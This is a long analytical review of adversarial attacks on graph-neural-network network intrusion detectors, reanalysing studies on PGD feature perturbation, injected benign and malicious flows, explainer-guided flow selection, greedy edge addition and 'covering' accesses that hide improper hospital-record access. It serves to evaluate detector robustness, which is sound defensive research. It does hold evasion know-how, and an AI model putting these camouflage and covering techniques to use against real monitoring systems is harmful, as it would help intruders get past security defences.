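Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Hierarchical-Aware Edge Attention Learning Method for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested E-GraphSAGE and Anomal-E against changes optimised with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the detector's error L responds to a small change in each feature. It then repeats the update

Δ ← clip(Δ + α · sign(∇L))

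where Δ is the change so far, ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to Δ, α is the size of each step, and "clip" keeps every feature's change between −ε and +ε. In words, each step pushes every feature in whichever direction makes the detector more wrong, up to a fixed limit. The calculation requires the detector's internals, so Zhan and colleagues class PGD as a white-box method.

At first sight the results overturn the reassuring ones. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Anomal-E's accuracy under attack was only 12%. E-GCN, a variant of E-GraphSAGE that Yan and colleagues built for comparison, fell from 99% to 54%. But accuracy is a poor measure of evasion when one class is much larger than the other. About 88% of the records in this dataset are benign, so two useless detectors make a helpful comparison:

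| Detector | Accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE under attack | 81.66% |
| E-GCN under attack | 53.50% |
| Anomal-E under attack | 11.97% |
| A detector that flags nothing | 88.05% |
| A detector that flags everything | 11.95% |

The last two rows assume that the test data have the same mix as the whole dataset. If so, a detector that flagged nothing, and so missed every attack, would still be right 88% of the time. All three graph detectors did worse than that, so they must have flagged many benign records. Anomal-E's accuracy is nearly the same as that of a detector that flags everything. This many false alarms could cause alarm fatigue, but they would not hide the intrusion.

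Yan and colleagues' formula may explain the false alarms, because it changes the features of the whole graph, including benign records. An intruder has little control over other people's traffic. The paper's reported success rate is the share of altered records that the detector misclassifies, including any it misclassified before the change.

On ToN-IoT, E-GraphSAGE's accuracy under attack was 19.58%, which looks more like real evasion. Yan and colleagues report that attacks make up more than 80% of these data, and their own detector, AH-EAT, had an accuracy of 80.42% on unaltered data. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, as one would expect if AH-EAT had labelled every record an attack and E-GraphSAGE, once attacked, had labelled every record benign. In that case, the evasion hid every malicious record. However, E-GraphSAGE's accuracy before the attack was 81.47%, barely better than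 it would have got by labelling every record an attack. The versions of E-GraphSAGE that Venturi and colleagues trained on ToN-IoT were much stronger, with an average detection rate of 97% and precision of 98%, so this result is little evidence of how they would fare.

Yan and colleagues report the same success rate, 88.03%, for Anomal-E on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and for a version of AH-EAT without adversarial training on UNSW-NB15. The two datasets have quite different mixes of benign and malicious records, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

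*On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It trains E-GraphSAGE without labels, using the same general approach as Anomal-E, and tests it on the same CIC-IDS2018 benchmark. On adversarial samples, accuracy was 26% to 59% higher than that of conventional models. The detector may still not be robust, since the conventional models' accuracy may have been very low. But the result is hard to reconcile with Anomal-E's near-total failure in Yan and colleagues' experiment unless the attacks were very different. The 2026 study used what it calls "traditional" adversarial attacks.

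Optimised changes also tend to produce impossible traffic. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested PGD and a simpler gradient method on a detector that does not use a graph, and checked whether each altered record's features were still consistent with each other. When the largest changes were allowed, almost all the successful evasions that altered traffic volume, alone or with other features, broke at least one of the tested relationships between features. Records extracted from actual packets broke none. Yan and colleagues' training algorithm includes a "protocol projection" step meant to keep changes within protocol rules, but they do not define it, so their accuracy figures are best read as the effect of editing the detector's input directly.

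Some recent attacks optimise features without changing the malicious records. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, choose the statistics of the flow records they add, so the method is also a structural attack.

### Can fixed changes establish robustness?

Testing a detector on a list of feature changes can show that it is not robust, but it can prove robustness only if the list is certain to contain the worst case.

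Venturi and colleagues' test can miss the changes that most lower a graph neural network's score. For a step of size s, the 15 combinations and the unaltered record are the 16 corners of a four-dimensional box, in which each feature rises by between 0 and s. Testing the corners would be enough if the score were a weighted sum of the four features, because the lowest score would then always be at a corner. A graph neural network's score is not a weighted sum, so the lowest score could be anywhere in the box. The score also depends on neighbouring records, but the test makes the same change to every malicious record at once.

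The published curves also average over the 15 combinations, so they could conceal a single successful one, which is all an attacker needs. If one combination let every attack go undetected and the other 14 left the detection rate at 0.93, the average would still be 0.87. This matters for CTU-13, where the average dips slightly at the end. On ToN-IoT the average does not fall at all, so a large hidden failure is unlikely there.

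Besides transferring changes from a surrogate model, Zaro used attacks that query the detector directly and a search designed for decision trees. Zaro then used an exact optimisation method to check whether these searches had missed successful combinations of changes. The exact search confirmed the high scores of random forest and XGBoost. Neither Pujol-Perich and colleagues nor Venturi and colleagues ran comparable tests on their graph models, so the evidence that these particular tree-based models are robust is stronger than the evidence for the graph models.

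The way researchers divide their data can also make a detector look better than it is. Pujol-Perich and colleagues split theirs at random, which can put very similar records from one attack into both the training and the test data. When Zaro instead trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the worst detection rate of a convolutional neural network under attack fell from 91% to 80%. Random forest and XGBoost lost less than two percentage points.

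Even a convincing result would apply only to altered versions of known attacks. When Zaro left an entire family of attacks out of the training data, XGBoost detected 40% of that family's records on average, compared with 99.7% of altered records from families it had seen.

The tests with fixed changes therefore suggest that an intruder who knows little about the detector, and who pads or slows down malicious traffic without feedback, is unlikely to escape the graph models tested so far. They give much less assurance against an attacker who can tailor the changes to a graph neural network. The results of Zhou and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues suggest that such an attacker can do damage, but neither study establishes how many real attacks would get past a well-trained detector.

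## What happens when connections or hosts are added at random?

Fixed changes to malicious records barely affected E-GraphSAGE or LineGraphSAGE. In the same study, Venturi and colleagues found that adding other records around unchanged malicious ones was far more effective. With one extra benign record per compromised node, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the botnet traffic it had caught before. LineGraphSAGE's detection declined more slowly.

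Averaging is a likely reason for the difference. The feature attack raised up to four statistics by fixed amounts, which doesn't necessarily make a record look benign. A copied benign record has ordinary values for every statistic, so adding it to a node moves the node's average for all of them towards normal traffic.

### The detectors before the attack

Venturi and colleagues tested both models on five botnets from CTU-13 and eight attack types from ToN-IoT. With one classifier for each, that makes 26 detectors. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. On unaltered traffic, the averages were high:

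| Dataset | E-GraphSAGE: F1 | Detection rate | LineGraphSAGE: F1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 0.942 | 93.4% | 0.951 | 91.6% |
| ToN-IoT | 0.978 | 97.1% | 0.986 | 98.0% |

The 0.951 average is probably a little too high. It includes an F1 of 0.991 for the Virut botnet, where precision was 0.933 and the detection rate 0.882. F1 always lies between precision and detection rate, and here it should be about 0.907. Correcting it lowers the average to 0.935, slightly below E-GraphSAGE's. LineGraphSAGE's better results under attack on CTU-13 therefore do not come from a higher F1 before the attack.

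### Added benign connections

In the first test, every compromised node sent 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 extra benign flows to random destinations. E-GraphSAGE's detection rate on the botnets collapsed at the first step, with one extra flow per node. On ToN-IoT, its detection rate fell substantially within the first few steps for most attack types. LineGraphSAGE's detection rate declined more gradually, but for most of the botnets it fell below 50% when each node sent more than five extra flows.

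Venturi and colleagues plot these rates without listing them, but Galli and colleagues, an overlapping team, later gave a firmer figure for E-GraphSAGE. They repeated the test on newly trained detectors as the baseline for a retraining defence. Their Menti detector caught every malicious record on clean traffic, but its average detection rate under added benign flows was 2.7%. This average must cover only the five attacked graphs, because including the clean graph would have raised it above 16%. The five rates therefore add up to about 13.5%, so the detector caught at most about 14% of the malicious records even with one extra flow per node.

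For LineGraphSAGE, exact figures come from Galli, Venturi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, who used randomly chosen benign flows as a baseline for more selective attacks. They report the share of the original detection rate that each detector lost, averaged over the same five steps. Converted back into detection rates, the results for the botnets are:

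| Botnet | Clean detection rate | Average loss | Average detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 77% | 7% | 71% |
| Rbot | 99% | 18% | 81% |
| Virut | 91% | 10% | 82% |
| Menti | 93% | 46% | 50% |
| Murlo | 96% | 67% | 32% |

On ToN-IoT, the average loss was 13%, and no attack type lost more than 19%. The models differ most clearly on Menti, where LineGraphSAGE still caught about half of the malicious records on average and E-GraphSAGE caught almost none. The figures come from separate experiments with different samples of the data, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

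Galli and colleagues describe their LineGraphSAGE results as consistent with the 2024 study. Both studies found losses, but theirs look smaller. If the detection rate for Neris had fallen below 50% at both 10 and 20 added flows, the average loss would have been at least 14%, twice the reported figure. The same calculation rules out such a fall for Rbot and Virut, assuming that added flows never raised the detection rate. So only Menti and Murlo can have fallen that far at both steps, whereas the 2024 study reported such a fall for most of the botnets. LineGraphSAGE may be more robust than the 2024 curves suggest, or its robustness may vary widely between training runs and samples.

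### What "one added flow" means

Venturi and colleagues conclude that a "negligible number" of new communications is enough to do severe damage. The number is small for each node, but one infected computer can account for thousands of address-and-port nodes, and each of them sends its own extra flow. The total therefore differs greatly between the test graphs:

| Test graph | Malicious records | Compromised nodes | Malicious records per node | Edges before attack | Increase from one flow per node |
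|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 20,284 | 13,755 | 1.5 | 473,646 | 2.9% |
| Menti | 204 | 201 | 1.0 | 8,558 | 2.3% |
| DDoS | 3,682 | 3,546 | 1.0 | 77,834 | 4.6% |
| Scanning | 4,856 | 599 | 8.1 | 102,706 | 0.6% |
| DoS | 4,630 | 202 | 22.9 | 97,899 | 0.2% |

Adding one flow per node creates 13,755 new edges in the Neris graph but only 202 in the DoS graph. At 20 flows per node, the Neris graph gains 275,100 edges, more than half as many as it already had.

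The true shares may be about twice as large, because each record seems to appear as two edges, one in each direction. With ten benign records for every malicious one, a graph should have 11 edges per malicious record, but the later tables by Galli and colleagues have almost exactly 22. The 2024 test graphs have between 21 and 42, so they probably double the count too, although doubling alone does not explain the highest ratios. If each record does count twice, adding one flow per node enlarges the Neris graph by 5.8% and the DoS graph by 0.4%.

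The number of malicious records per node better explains why the attack works, because an added record moves the average most at nodes with few records. At a node with a single malicious record, one addition moves the average halfway to the benign value. The shift is about 40% in the Neris graph, which has 1.5 malicious records per node, and about 4% in the DoS graph. These figures leave out any benign records already at the node, but they show that adding only 2% or 3% to the whole graph can greatly change the neighbourhoods of malicious nodes.

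The node definition also makes the attack less like ordinary traffic than it sounds. An operating system normally picks a new port for each outgoing connection, so everyday browsing from an infected computer would add new nodes to this graph and leave the averages at the malicious nodes unchanged. In the experiment, each copied record instead uses the port of a compromised node. If a detector treated a whole computer as one node, the ports would not have to match, but each node would have many more records, so one added record would move the average less.

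In the 2024 experiments, the extra flows were added to a graph built from an entire test set. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks in Network Intrusion Detection*, criticise this common practice because the recordings span hours or days, and a real detector cannot wait that long to raise an alert. They split the test traffic into time windows instead. A one-second window of the Neris data held an average of 3 malicious and 12 benign records. An added flow can affect a malicious record only if both fall into the same window, so an attacker facing short windows would have to keep adding flows. But each node would have fewer records in a short window, so each added flow would carry more weight. The 2024 experiments do not show which effect is larger.

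### Why did the DoS detectors hold up?

Adding benign flows, even 20 per node, had no visible effect on the denial-of-service (DoS) detectors. Venturi and colleagues suggest that the attacker had too little influence because the DoS test graph has only 202 compromised nodes, the fewest of any ToN-IoT test graph. They did not test this explanation, for example by removing compromised nodes from another graph. The number of compromised nodes cannot be the whole reason, because the Menti graph has 201 and the performance of E-GraphSAGE's Menti detector collapsed. However, the Menti graph is also much smaller.

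The averages support the explanation for small additions but not clearly for large ones. In the DoS graph, adding 20 benign records to 22.9 malicious ones should move the average almost halfway to the benign value. That is further than one addition moves it in the Neris graph, yet E-GraphSAGE failed on Neris and not on DoS. This may be because the attack records are spread unevenly. If most of them belong to a few nodes with hundreds of records each, 20 additions would barely change the averages at those nodes.

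Another possibility is that DoS records have such distinctive statistics that even a diluted average looks malicious. The windowed tests give this some support. E-GraphSAGE's DoS detector kept an F1 of 1.000 in one-second windows. These windows averaged one malicious and one benign record, so they had almost no structure. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues infer that the detector may rely on traffic statistics rather than patterns of connections.

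But the backdoor detector also scored 1.000 in one-second windows, and in the later LineGraphSAGE tests random benign flows cut its counterpart's detection rate by 15%, compared with 1% for the DoS detector. The two results come from different models, so they do not refute the idea, but recognising an attack without its surroundings evidently does not guarantee that a detector will ignore misleading ones.

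### Added malicious connections

In the second test, Venturi and colleagues added copies of malicious records, again in steps from 1 to 20 per compromised node, and directed them to random endpoints. E-GraphSAGE's detection rates fell less steeply than with benign flows, but in most cases they still approached zero at the larger steps. LineGraphSAGE was again more robust, but its detection rates also became inadequate as the number of copies grew.

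The proposed explanation is that malicious records are harder to spot when they arrive at nodes whose other traffic is benign. This explains how the added records might escape detection, but it explains less well how they would hide the original attack, because more malicious records at a source should keep that source's average looking malicious.

For five attack types (Neris, Menti, injection, password cracking and cross-site scripting), detection improved again at the largest steps. Venturi and colleagues conclude that malicious flows in such large numbers form patterns the classifiers recognise. Galli and colleagues saw similar rebounds in their rerun and give the same explanation, but neither study isolates the patterns or tests whether the detectors respond to them.

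The way the studies count malicious samples could also produce a rebound. Venturi and colleagues measure the detection rate over "the malicious samples" but don't say whether these include the added ones. At 20 additions per node, the Neris attack adds 275,100 malicious records to the original 20,284. If all of them count, the additions make up 93% of the total, and the detection rate mostly measures whether the detector catches them. The rate could then rise without the detector catching any more of the original connections. A rebound would help a defender either way, since it means more alerts from compromised machines.

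The detectors for distributed denial of service (DDoS) behaved differently again. Benign additions severely reduced their detection rates, but malicious additions left them almost unchanged, especially for E-GraphSAGE. Venturi and colleagues suggest that because DDoS attacks already involve many malicious flows from compromised nodes, adding more may not break the pattern. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, since the DDoS test graph has barely more than one malicious record per compromised node because the attack uses so many different ports. If malicious records are concentrated anywhere, it is more likely at the victim's end. The added flows go to random endpoints and would mostly leave the victim's neighbourhood intact, which could also explain the stability. These experiments did not test the two explanations against each other.

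### Added hosts

In the third test, Venturi and colleagues sent benign flows from compromised nodes to endpoints that were not yet in the graph. They added 1, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 new nodes, each with 1, 5 or 20 flows. A single new node had no apparent effect on E-GraphSAGE. Its detection rate fell clearly from about 100 new nodes with at least 5 flows each, and approached zero for almost every attack type at 1,000 nodes with 20 flows each. LineGraphSAGE mostly withstood even the largest additions, though its detectors for the Murlo botnet and for scanning were the main exceptions and declined sharply.

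Venturi and colleagues conclude that adding nodes takes far more effort than adding edges. But the two tests count effort differently. In the benign-flow test, "1" means one flow from every compromised node. In the new-node test, it means one new node in the entire graph, and the total number of added flows is the number of new nodes times the flows per node. Dividing that total by the number of compromised nodes puts the tests on the same scale:

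| Addition | Flows per compromised node: Neris | Menti | DoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benign flow from each node | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 new node, 1 flow | less than 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 new nodes, 5 flows each | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 new nodes, 20 flows each | 1.5 | 100 | 99 |

On the Neris graph, only the largest new-node attack adds as many flows as the smallest benign-flow attack. Adding a single new node with one flow can change the neighbourhood of only one compromised node out of 13,755, so its lack of effect is unsurprising.

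E-GraphSAGE's formula also gives little reason to expect a flow to a new node to have less effect than a flow to an existing one. In the original version, a benign record changes the source's average by the same amount in either case. Part of the apparent difference may therefore come from the number of added flows, which a fair comparison would hold fixed. Two attacks on the Menti graph nearly match in this respect, since 10 new nodes with 20 flows each add 200 flows and the smallest benign-flow attack adds 201, but Venturi and colleagues discuss only the overall trends.

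### Why line graphs may resist better

LineGraphSAGE was the more robust model in nearly all of these tests. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this is because a flow graph represents the network directly, so added connections distort an attack's pattern, while some changes affect a line graph less. This explanation mostly restates the result, and they did not test it separately.

The way the two models compute their embeddings suggests a more specific reason. LineGraphSAGE keeps a record's own statistics separate, so added traffic cannot overwrite them. E-GraphSAGE feeds those statistics into the embedding through averages, which added traffic changes.

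Line graphs also pool the neighbours differently. Take a malicious record that is the only one at its source, and suppose its destination has 49 other records. All of them have a value of 0.9 on some feature. The attacker adds one benign record, at 0.1, to the source:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flow graph: average at the source | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Line graph: average of the record's neighbours | 0.9 | 0.884 |
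| Line graph: the record's own value | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the flow graph, the source has its own average, and one addition moves it halfway toward the added value. The line graph averages the records from both endpoints together, so a busy destination dilutes what the attacker adds at the source. This doesn't help when the destination also has few connections, because the added record may then be the only neighbour. That might be why the small Menti and Murlo graphs were the hardest for LineGraphSAGE. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Galli and colleagues, also links the large losses on these botnets to graph size.

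None of this establishes that the line graph itself is responsible, because the two models differ both in the graph they use and in whether they preserve a record's own statistics. Testing a version of E-GraphSAGE that keeps each record's statistics alongside the averages would distinguish between the two explanations.

The line graph is large because its number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of records at each endpoint. The attack enlarges it further. Twenty flows added at one node are all neighbours of each other, which creates 190 links before counting any to existing records. Across the 13,755 compromised nodes in the Neris graph, that comes to about 2.6 million links. Some researchers build the line graph directly to avoid the conversion step, as Mouzaoui and colleagues note, but the finished graph is just as large. GraphSAGE can limit the computation by sampling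 a fixed number of neighbours for each node, as Lo and colleagues explain. The result for a given record would then depend partly on how many of the attacker's additions were sampled.

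## Do carefully chosen connections do more damage than random ones?

Of the three studies in which the attacker chooses what to add, only one gives figures for the gain over random additions. Galli and colleagues found that, on all 13 detectors they tested, benign flow records chosen with Integrated Gradients, an explanation method, hid more malicious traffic than the same number chosen at random. The gain was large for two small botnet graphs and modest for the rest. Choosing records this way required a level of access to the detector that few intruders would have.

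### Choosing which records to copy

Galli and colleagues designed their study to compare explainers, which are methods that score each part of a model's input by its influence on the output. An analyst could use these scores to check why a detector raised an alert. But different explainers give different scores, and labelling the correct explanation by hand takes a lot of expert time. Researchers often test explainers by deleting the high-scoring parts of the input and seeing how the predictions change. Galli and colleagues object that the remaining graph may not resemble real traffic, so they add records instead.

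They first ran each explainer on a trained LineGraphSAGE detector and its clean test graph to score every flow record, then kept only the top-scoring tenth of the benign records. They repeated the random-addition attack of Venturi and colleagues at the same five steps, from 1 to 20 benign flows per compromised node, but copied the added records only from this tenth.

Galli and colleagues measured attack severity, the share of its original detection rate that a detector loses. A severity of 0 means the detection rate did not change, and 1 means the detector no longer catches anything. They assume that the explainer behind the most severe attack best identified what influences the detector's decisions.

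They compared five explainers:

- **Dummy Explainer** assigns random scores and serves as the baseline.
- **Saliency** measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature.
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up that response along a path from a baseline value to the feature's actual value.
- **GNNExplainer** looks for the part of the graph that shares the most information with the prediction.
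- **GraphMask** drops edges and observes the effect on the prediction.

Saliency and Integrated Gradients can give the same feature very different scores. Suppose the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the feature is at 2, a small change to it has no effect on the output, so its saliency is zero. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of 0, attributes the whole rise to the feature.

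The table gives the severity for each explainer, averaged over the five steps and then over the detectors for each dataset:

| Explainer | CTU-13 (5 detectors) | ToN-IoT (8 detectors) | Detectors on which it beat random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy Explainer (random) | 0.296 | 0.126 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.422 | 0.195 | 13 of 13 |
| Saliency | 0.347 | 0.107 | 6 of 13 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.273 | 0.119 | 2 of 13 |
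| GraphMask | 0.272 | 0.166 | 9 of 13 |

The random scores go through the same top-tenth selection, so every attack makes the same number of additions from an equally large pool, and only the choice of records differs. If that choice made no difference, a given explainer would beat random scoring on all 13 detectors about once in 8,000 tries. The detectors may share some benign traffic, so they may not be fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

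Connections chosen with Integrated Gradients were the only ones that did more damage than random ones every time, and they produced the most severe attack on 10 of the 13 detectors. Saliency was slightly ahead on the Rbot botnet, and GraphMask was ahead on DDoS and DoS. Galli and colleagues conclude that only the attacks based on Integrated Gradients were more effective than random ones, which is too strong because Saliency also beat the random baseline on average on CTU-13, as did GraphMask on ToN-IoT.

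Converting severity back into detection rates shows how uneven the gain was:

| Botnet | Average detection rate, random records | Average detection rate, records chosen with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Neris | 71% | 69% |
| Rbot | 81% | 76% |
| Virut | 82% | 78% |
| Menti | 50% | 25% |
| Murlo | 32% | 10% |

Menti and Murlo account for about 80% of the total gain in severity on CTU-13. On ToN-IoT, choosing the records lowered the average detection rate from about 87% to 80%. Neither random nor chosen additions had much effect on the DoS detector.

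Galli and colleagues say the Menti and Murlo results show how effective explanations are on small graphs, but the number of added records is also very large for graphs of this size. The Murlo test set has 2,434 flow records, 215 of them malicious. If it has about one compromised node per malicious record, as the Murlo graph in the earlier study did, then 20 flows from each node add more than 4,000 records. The top tenth of the benign records contains only about 220, so the attacker would send copies of each one about 19 times. An analyst or a simple statistical alarm might well detect this repetition.

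The study covers only LineGraphSAGE, which Galli and colleagues chose partly because it is more robust. Careful selection may add less against E-GraphSAGE. Random benign flows had already cut the detection rate of its Menti detector to a few percent, so even perfectly chosen ones could lower it only slightly further.

### Does a more damaging attack mean a better explanation?

Severity is a questionable measure of explanation quality because the attack discards each record's position in the graph. An explainer scores a record in its original position, but the attack copies only the record's statistics and gives the copy a new source and a random destination. This should favour Saliency and Integrated Gradients, which score traffic statistics, over GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which score graph structure.

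The results only partly fit this. GraphMask beat the random baseline on nine detectors. On DDoS, its severity was 0.273, compared with 0.187 for Integrated Gradients and 0.108 for random records. Galli and colleagues attribute GraphMask's lead on DDoS and DoS to the distinctive connection patterns of these attacks. But on DoS it led Integrated Gradients by only 0.005, and it is unclear how knowledge of those patterns would be preserved through the copying.

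This test ranks only benign records, so an explainer could also do badly on it while being right about why a detector flagged a malicious one. The results therefore show that Integrated Gradients is good at finding benign records that work as camouflage, but they don't show whether it gives analysts the most accurate explanation of an alert.

### Choosing where to connect

Galli and colleagues' attacker chooses the records but picks their destinations at random, whereas Mouzaoui and colleagues' attacker chooses the destinations and aims to cause false alarms. The target is E-GraphSAGE, trained on BoT-IoT, a public dataset with millions of flow records and six types of attack. The attacker can add at most 50 edges in total, all from endpoints it already controls.

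Mouzaoui and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the altered graph that makes the detector's error on benign records as large as possible:

maximise ℓ(M(A′, X, E), Y), subject to ‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ 2b

Here M is the detector, ℓ is its error, Y holds the true labels, and X and E are the features of the nodes and edges. A and A′ are tables showing which nodes are connected before and after the attack, and b is the number of edges the attacker may add. The limit is 2b because each edge appears twice in the table, once for each direction.

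Testing every possible set of 50 edges would take far too long, so Mouzaoui and colleagues use a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever single edge raises the error most. They argue this works well because the problem is "weakly submodular", which roughly means additions bring diminishing returns. In their experiment the error rose steeply with the first few edges and levelled off after about 10.

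The theory gives less assurance than Mouzaoui and colleagues suggest. The standard result for this kind of problem guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain, where γ measures how close the problem is to being submodular. The guaranteed share is 63% when γ = 1, but they put γ at no more than 1/b, which is 0.02 for 50 edges. If their γ has its usual meaning, the guaranteed share is at most 2% in that case. The search may do much better in practice, but the proof does not ensure a successful attack.

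The measured effect was still considerable:

| | Before the attack | After 50 added edges |
|---|---|---|
| Benign records wrongly flagged | 2% (about 28 of 1,375) | 16% (about 220 of 1,375) |
| Detection rate | 92% | 93% |

The fifty added connections caused about 190 extra false alarms, nearly four each. The number of malicious records in the test graph also rose by exactly 50, which implies that all the added connections carried malicious traffic. These results agree with Mouzaoui and colleagues' preliminary observation that malicious flows sent to busy benign hosts are the most likely to raise false alarms. Adding a connection to a busy host changes that host's average only slightly but affects many benign records.

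Mouzaoui and colleagues report that precision on malicious records fell from 98% to 85% after the attack. These figures match a calculation that weights benign and malicious records equally. In the actual test graph, malicious records outnumber benign ones by about 43 to 1, so precision would stay above 99%. With ten benign records for every malicious one, the same error rates would lower precision from 82% to 37%. The published overall accuracy is 89% both before and after the attack, but the class results imply about 95% before it, so the published pre-attack figure is probably a copying error.

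A false positive rate of 16% would probably not carry over to a larger network, because each added connection affects only the records near it and this test graph had just 1,375 benign records. The count of 190 extra false alarms is a better guide to the effect of 50 added connections, although a network with busier hosts could produce more or fewer.

Mouzaoui and colleagues did not test 50 random connections for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether choosing the destinations made the attack more damaging. The random malicious additions in Venturi and colleagues' study cannot serve as that comparison, because the study measured missed attacks and used other datasets.

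It is also unclear how realistic the chosen connections were. Mouzaoui and colleagues describe one version of the search that can pick any destination and another that can pick only destinations consistent with the network protocol. In the abstract they present the results as applying under realistic constraints, but in the discussion and conclusion they attribute them to the unconstrained version. An attacker limited to valid connections could do no more damage than the best unconstrained choice, and might do less.

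### Choosing endpoints and statistics together

GIANT, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, selects both the endpoints and the statistics of the flow records it adds. It leaves existing traffic unchanged, unlike the attack by Zhou and colleagues.

GIANT turns the flow records into a hypothetical line graph, then works in two phases. It first decides which endpoints the added flows should connect, then optimises the flows' features, balancing the damage against the risk of being noticed. It adds the flows in repeated rounds.

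The hypothetical graph is meant to make the attack independent of how the detector builds its own graph. This is plausible because flow records that share an endpoint can influence each other in both flow graphs and line graphs. But detectors differ in whether a node is a whole computer or one of its ports, and this affects which records are neighbours. An attack that assumes the wrong definition of a node could put its additions in the wrong place.

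According to the abstract, experiments on two public datasets, one from connected devices and one from a cloud environment, showed that GIANT was effective and efficient compared with existing attacks and worked across different detectors. The abstract does not name the detectors or datasets and gives no figures, including how many flows the attack added. The claimed transfer between detectors would matter most in practice, because an intruder could prepare the attack without access to the real detector. Without success rates, it is impossible to tell how much of its effect the attack keeps when used against a different detector.

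Detectors such as EULER ignore traffic statistics, so an attacker would gain nothing by optimising them. The choice of edges can still matter, however. Zhao and Hassan note that an existing attack that adds "covering" edges applies directly to EULER, VGRNN and ARGUS.

### Knowledge and budgets

The studies give the attacker very different resources:

| | Galli and colleagues | Mouzaoui and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues (GIANT) |
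|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Missed attacks | False alarms | Wrong decisions in general |
| Knowledge of the detector | Gradients of the trained model | Its error after each trial addition | Not stated in the abstract |
| Knowledge of the traffic | The full test graph | The full graph | Apparently less than the full graph |
| Random baseline | Yes | No | Comparison with existing attacks, without figures |
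| Budget | 1 to 20 flows per compromised node | 50 edges in total | Not stated in the abstract |

Galli and colleagues call their scenario grey-box and assume that the attacker has limited flow records and cannot see the detector's parameters. Yet they ran the explainers on the trained detector itself, and Integrated Gradients needs gradients that depend on those parameters. An attacker could compute explanations on a surrogate model instead, but Galli and colleagues did not test how well those would work. Their gain over random additions is therefore best read as the value of white-box access. The random attack, which needs no such access, still reached about 70% of the explainer-guided attack's severity on CTU-13 and 65% on ToN-IoT.

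Both attacks also face a timing problem. Galli et al. and Mouzaoui et al. chose their additions after seeing the graph of the traffic they wanted to disrupt, then inserted them into that same graph. A real attacker has to send the extra traffic while the detector is still collecting records, without knowing what other machines will do before the graph is complete. Past traffic may be a good enough guide on a network with regular traffic patterns, but neither study tested this.

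The greedy search also needs about half a million evaluations of the detector's error to choose 50 edges when there are 10,000 possible destinations. This is feasible on a copy of the model, but on a live network each trial would be a real connection and would change the graph.

The budgets cannot be compared on a single scale either. The 50 edges that Mouzaoui and colleagues add are less than 0.1% of their graph, whereas Venturi and colleagues add at least 201 records to each test graph even with one flow per compromised node. By total additions, Mouzaoui and colleagues' attack is much smaller. But if a single endpoint sends all 50 connections, as their threat model suggests, it sends more than twice as many as any one node in Galli and colleagues' largest attack.

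## Can unusual logins be hidden from detectors that learn normal behaviour?

Unlike E-GraphSAGE, the detectors VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS learn without examples of attacks, so an attacker has to make a malicious connection look expected for the machines involved. In simulations, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector hid most or all of the malicious connections in two public datasets by adding up to fifty ordinary-looking connections for each malicious one. The same attack mostly failed on traffic from a large company, probably because the detectors were already flagging a lot of harmless traffic.

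### Lateral movement as an unlikely edge

Written rules are bad at catching lateral movement, an intruder's spread from one machine to others, according to Larroche's *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (2026). Intruders often use the same remote-management software as administrators, so a rule that catches them may also flag routine maintenance. *CyberGFM* (2026) gives the example of a user in the personnel department who logs in as an administrator to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. The password may be valid, but that user would not normally make that connection.

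VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS compute the likelihood of a connection from the two machines' vectors and flag the connection if that likelihood is below a threshold. Each vector reflects the machine's connections in the current snapshot and, through a recurrent network, its earlier ones. Hajiramezanali and colleagues give a machine that is new to VGRNN a history of zeros, so its first vector depends only on its current connections.

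An intruder cannot change a machine's past but can add to its current connections. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The intruder's machine A has the vector (2, −1), a valuable server S has (0, 2), and an ordinary machine C has (2, 2). If A contacts C and message passing averages their vectors, A's becomes (2, 0.5). The scoring rule described in the first section gives these likelihoods:

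| Connection | Likelihood before A contacts C | Likelihood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| A to S | 0.12 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the connection to C never raises an alert, and the connection to S stops raising one. This is the basic idea of a covering attack, although real detectors use longer vectors and learned weights, and C's vector would change too.

### The original attack on hospital records

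Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), a different group from the developers of ARGUS, introduced this attack in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*. Hospitals often let staff open any patient's record, because a delay could be dangerous in an emergency, and look for improper access afterwards. Xu and colleagues built weekly graphs from a year of logs at a major hospital, linking staff to the patient visits whose records they opened. They had no confirmed cases of misuse, so they simulated some. Their graph neural network caught 78% of the simulated cases and wrongly flagged about 10% of legitimate accesses.

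The attacker wants to make one "target" access and adds "covering" accesses to disguise it. The attack succeeds only if the detector flags none of these accesses. This requirement is sensible because an alert on a covering access would also draw attention to the person who made it.

In one example, a nurse who normally opens infants' records wants to see an elderly man's. The nurse first opens the records of new mothers, then those of other women, and gradually those of older patients. After 20 such accesses, the detector no longer flags the nurse for opening the man's record.

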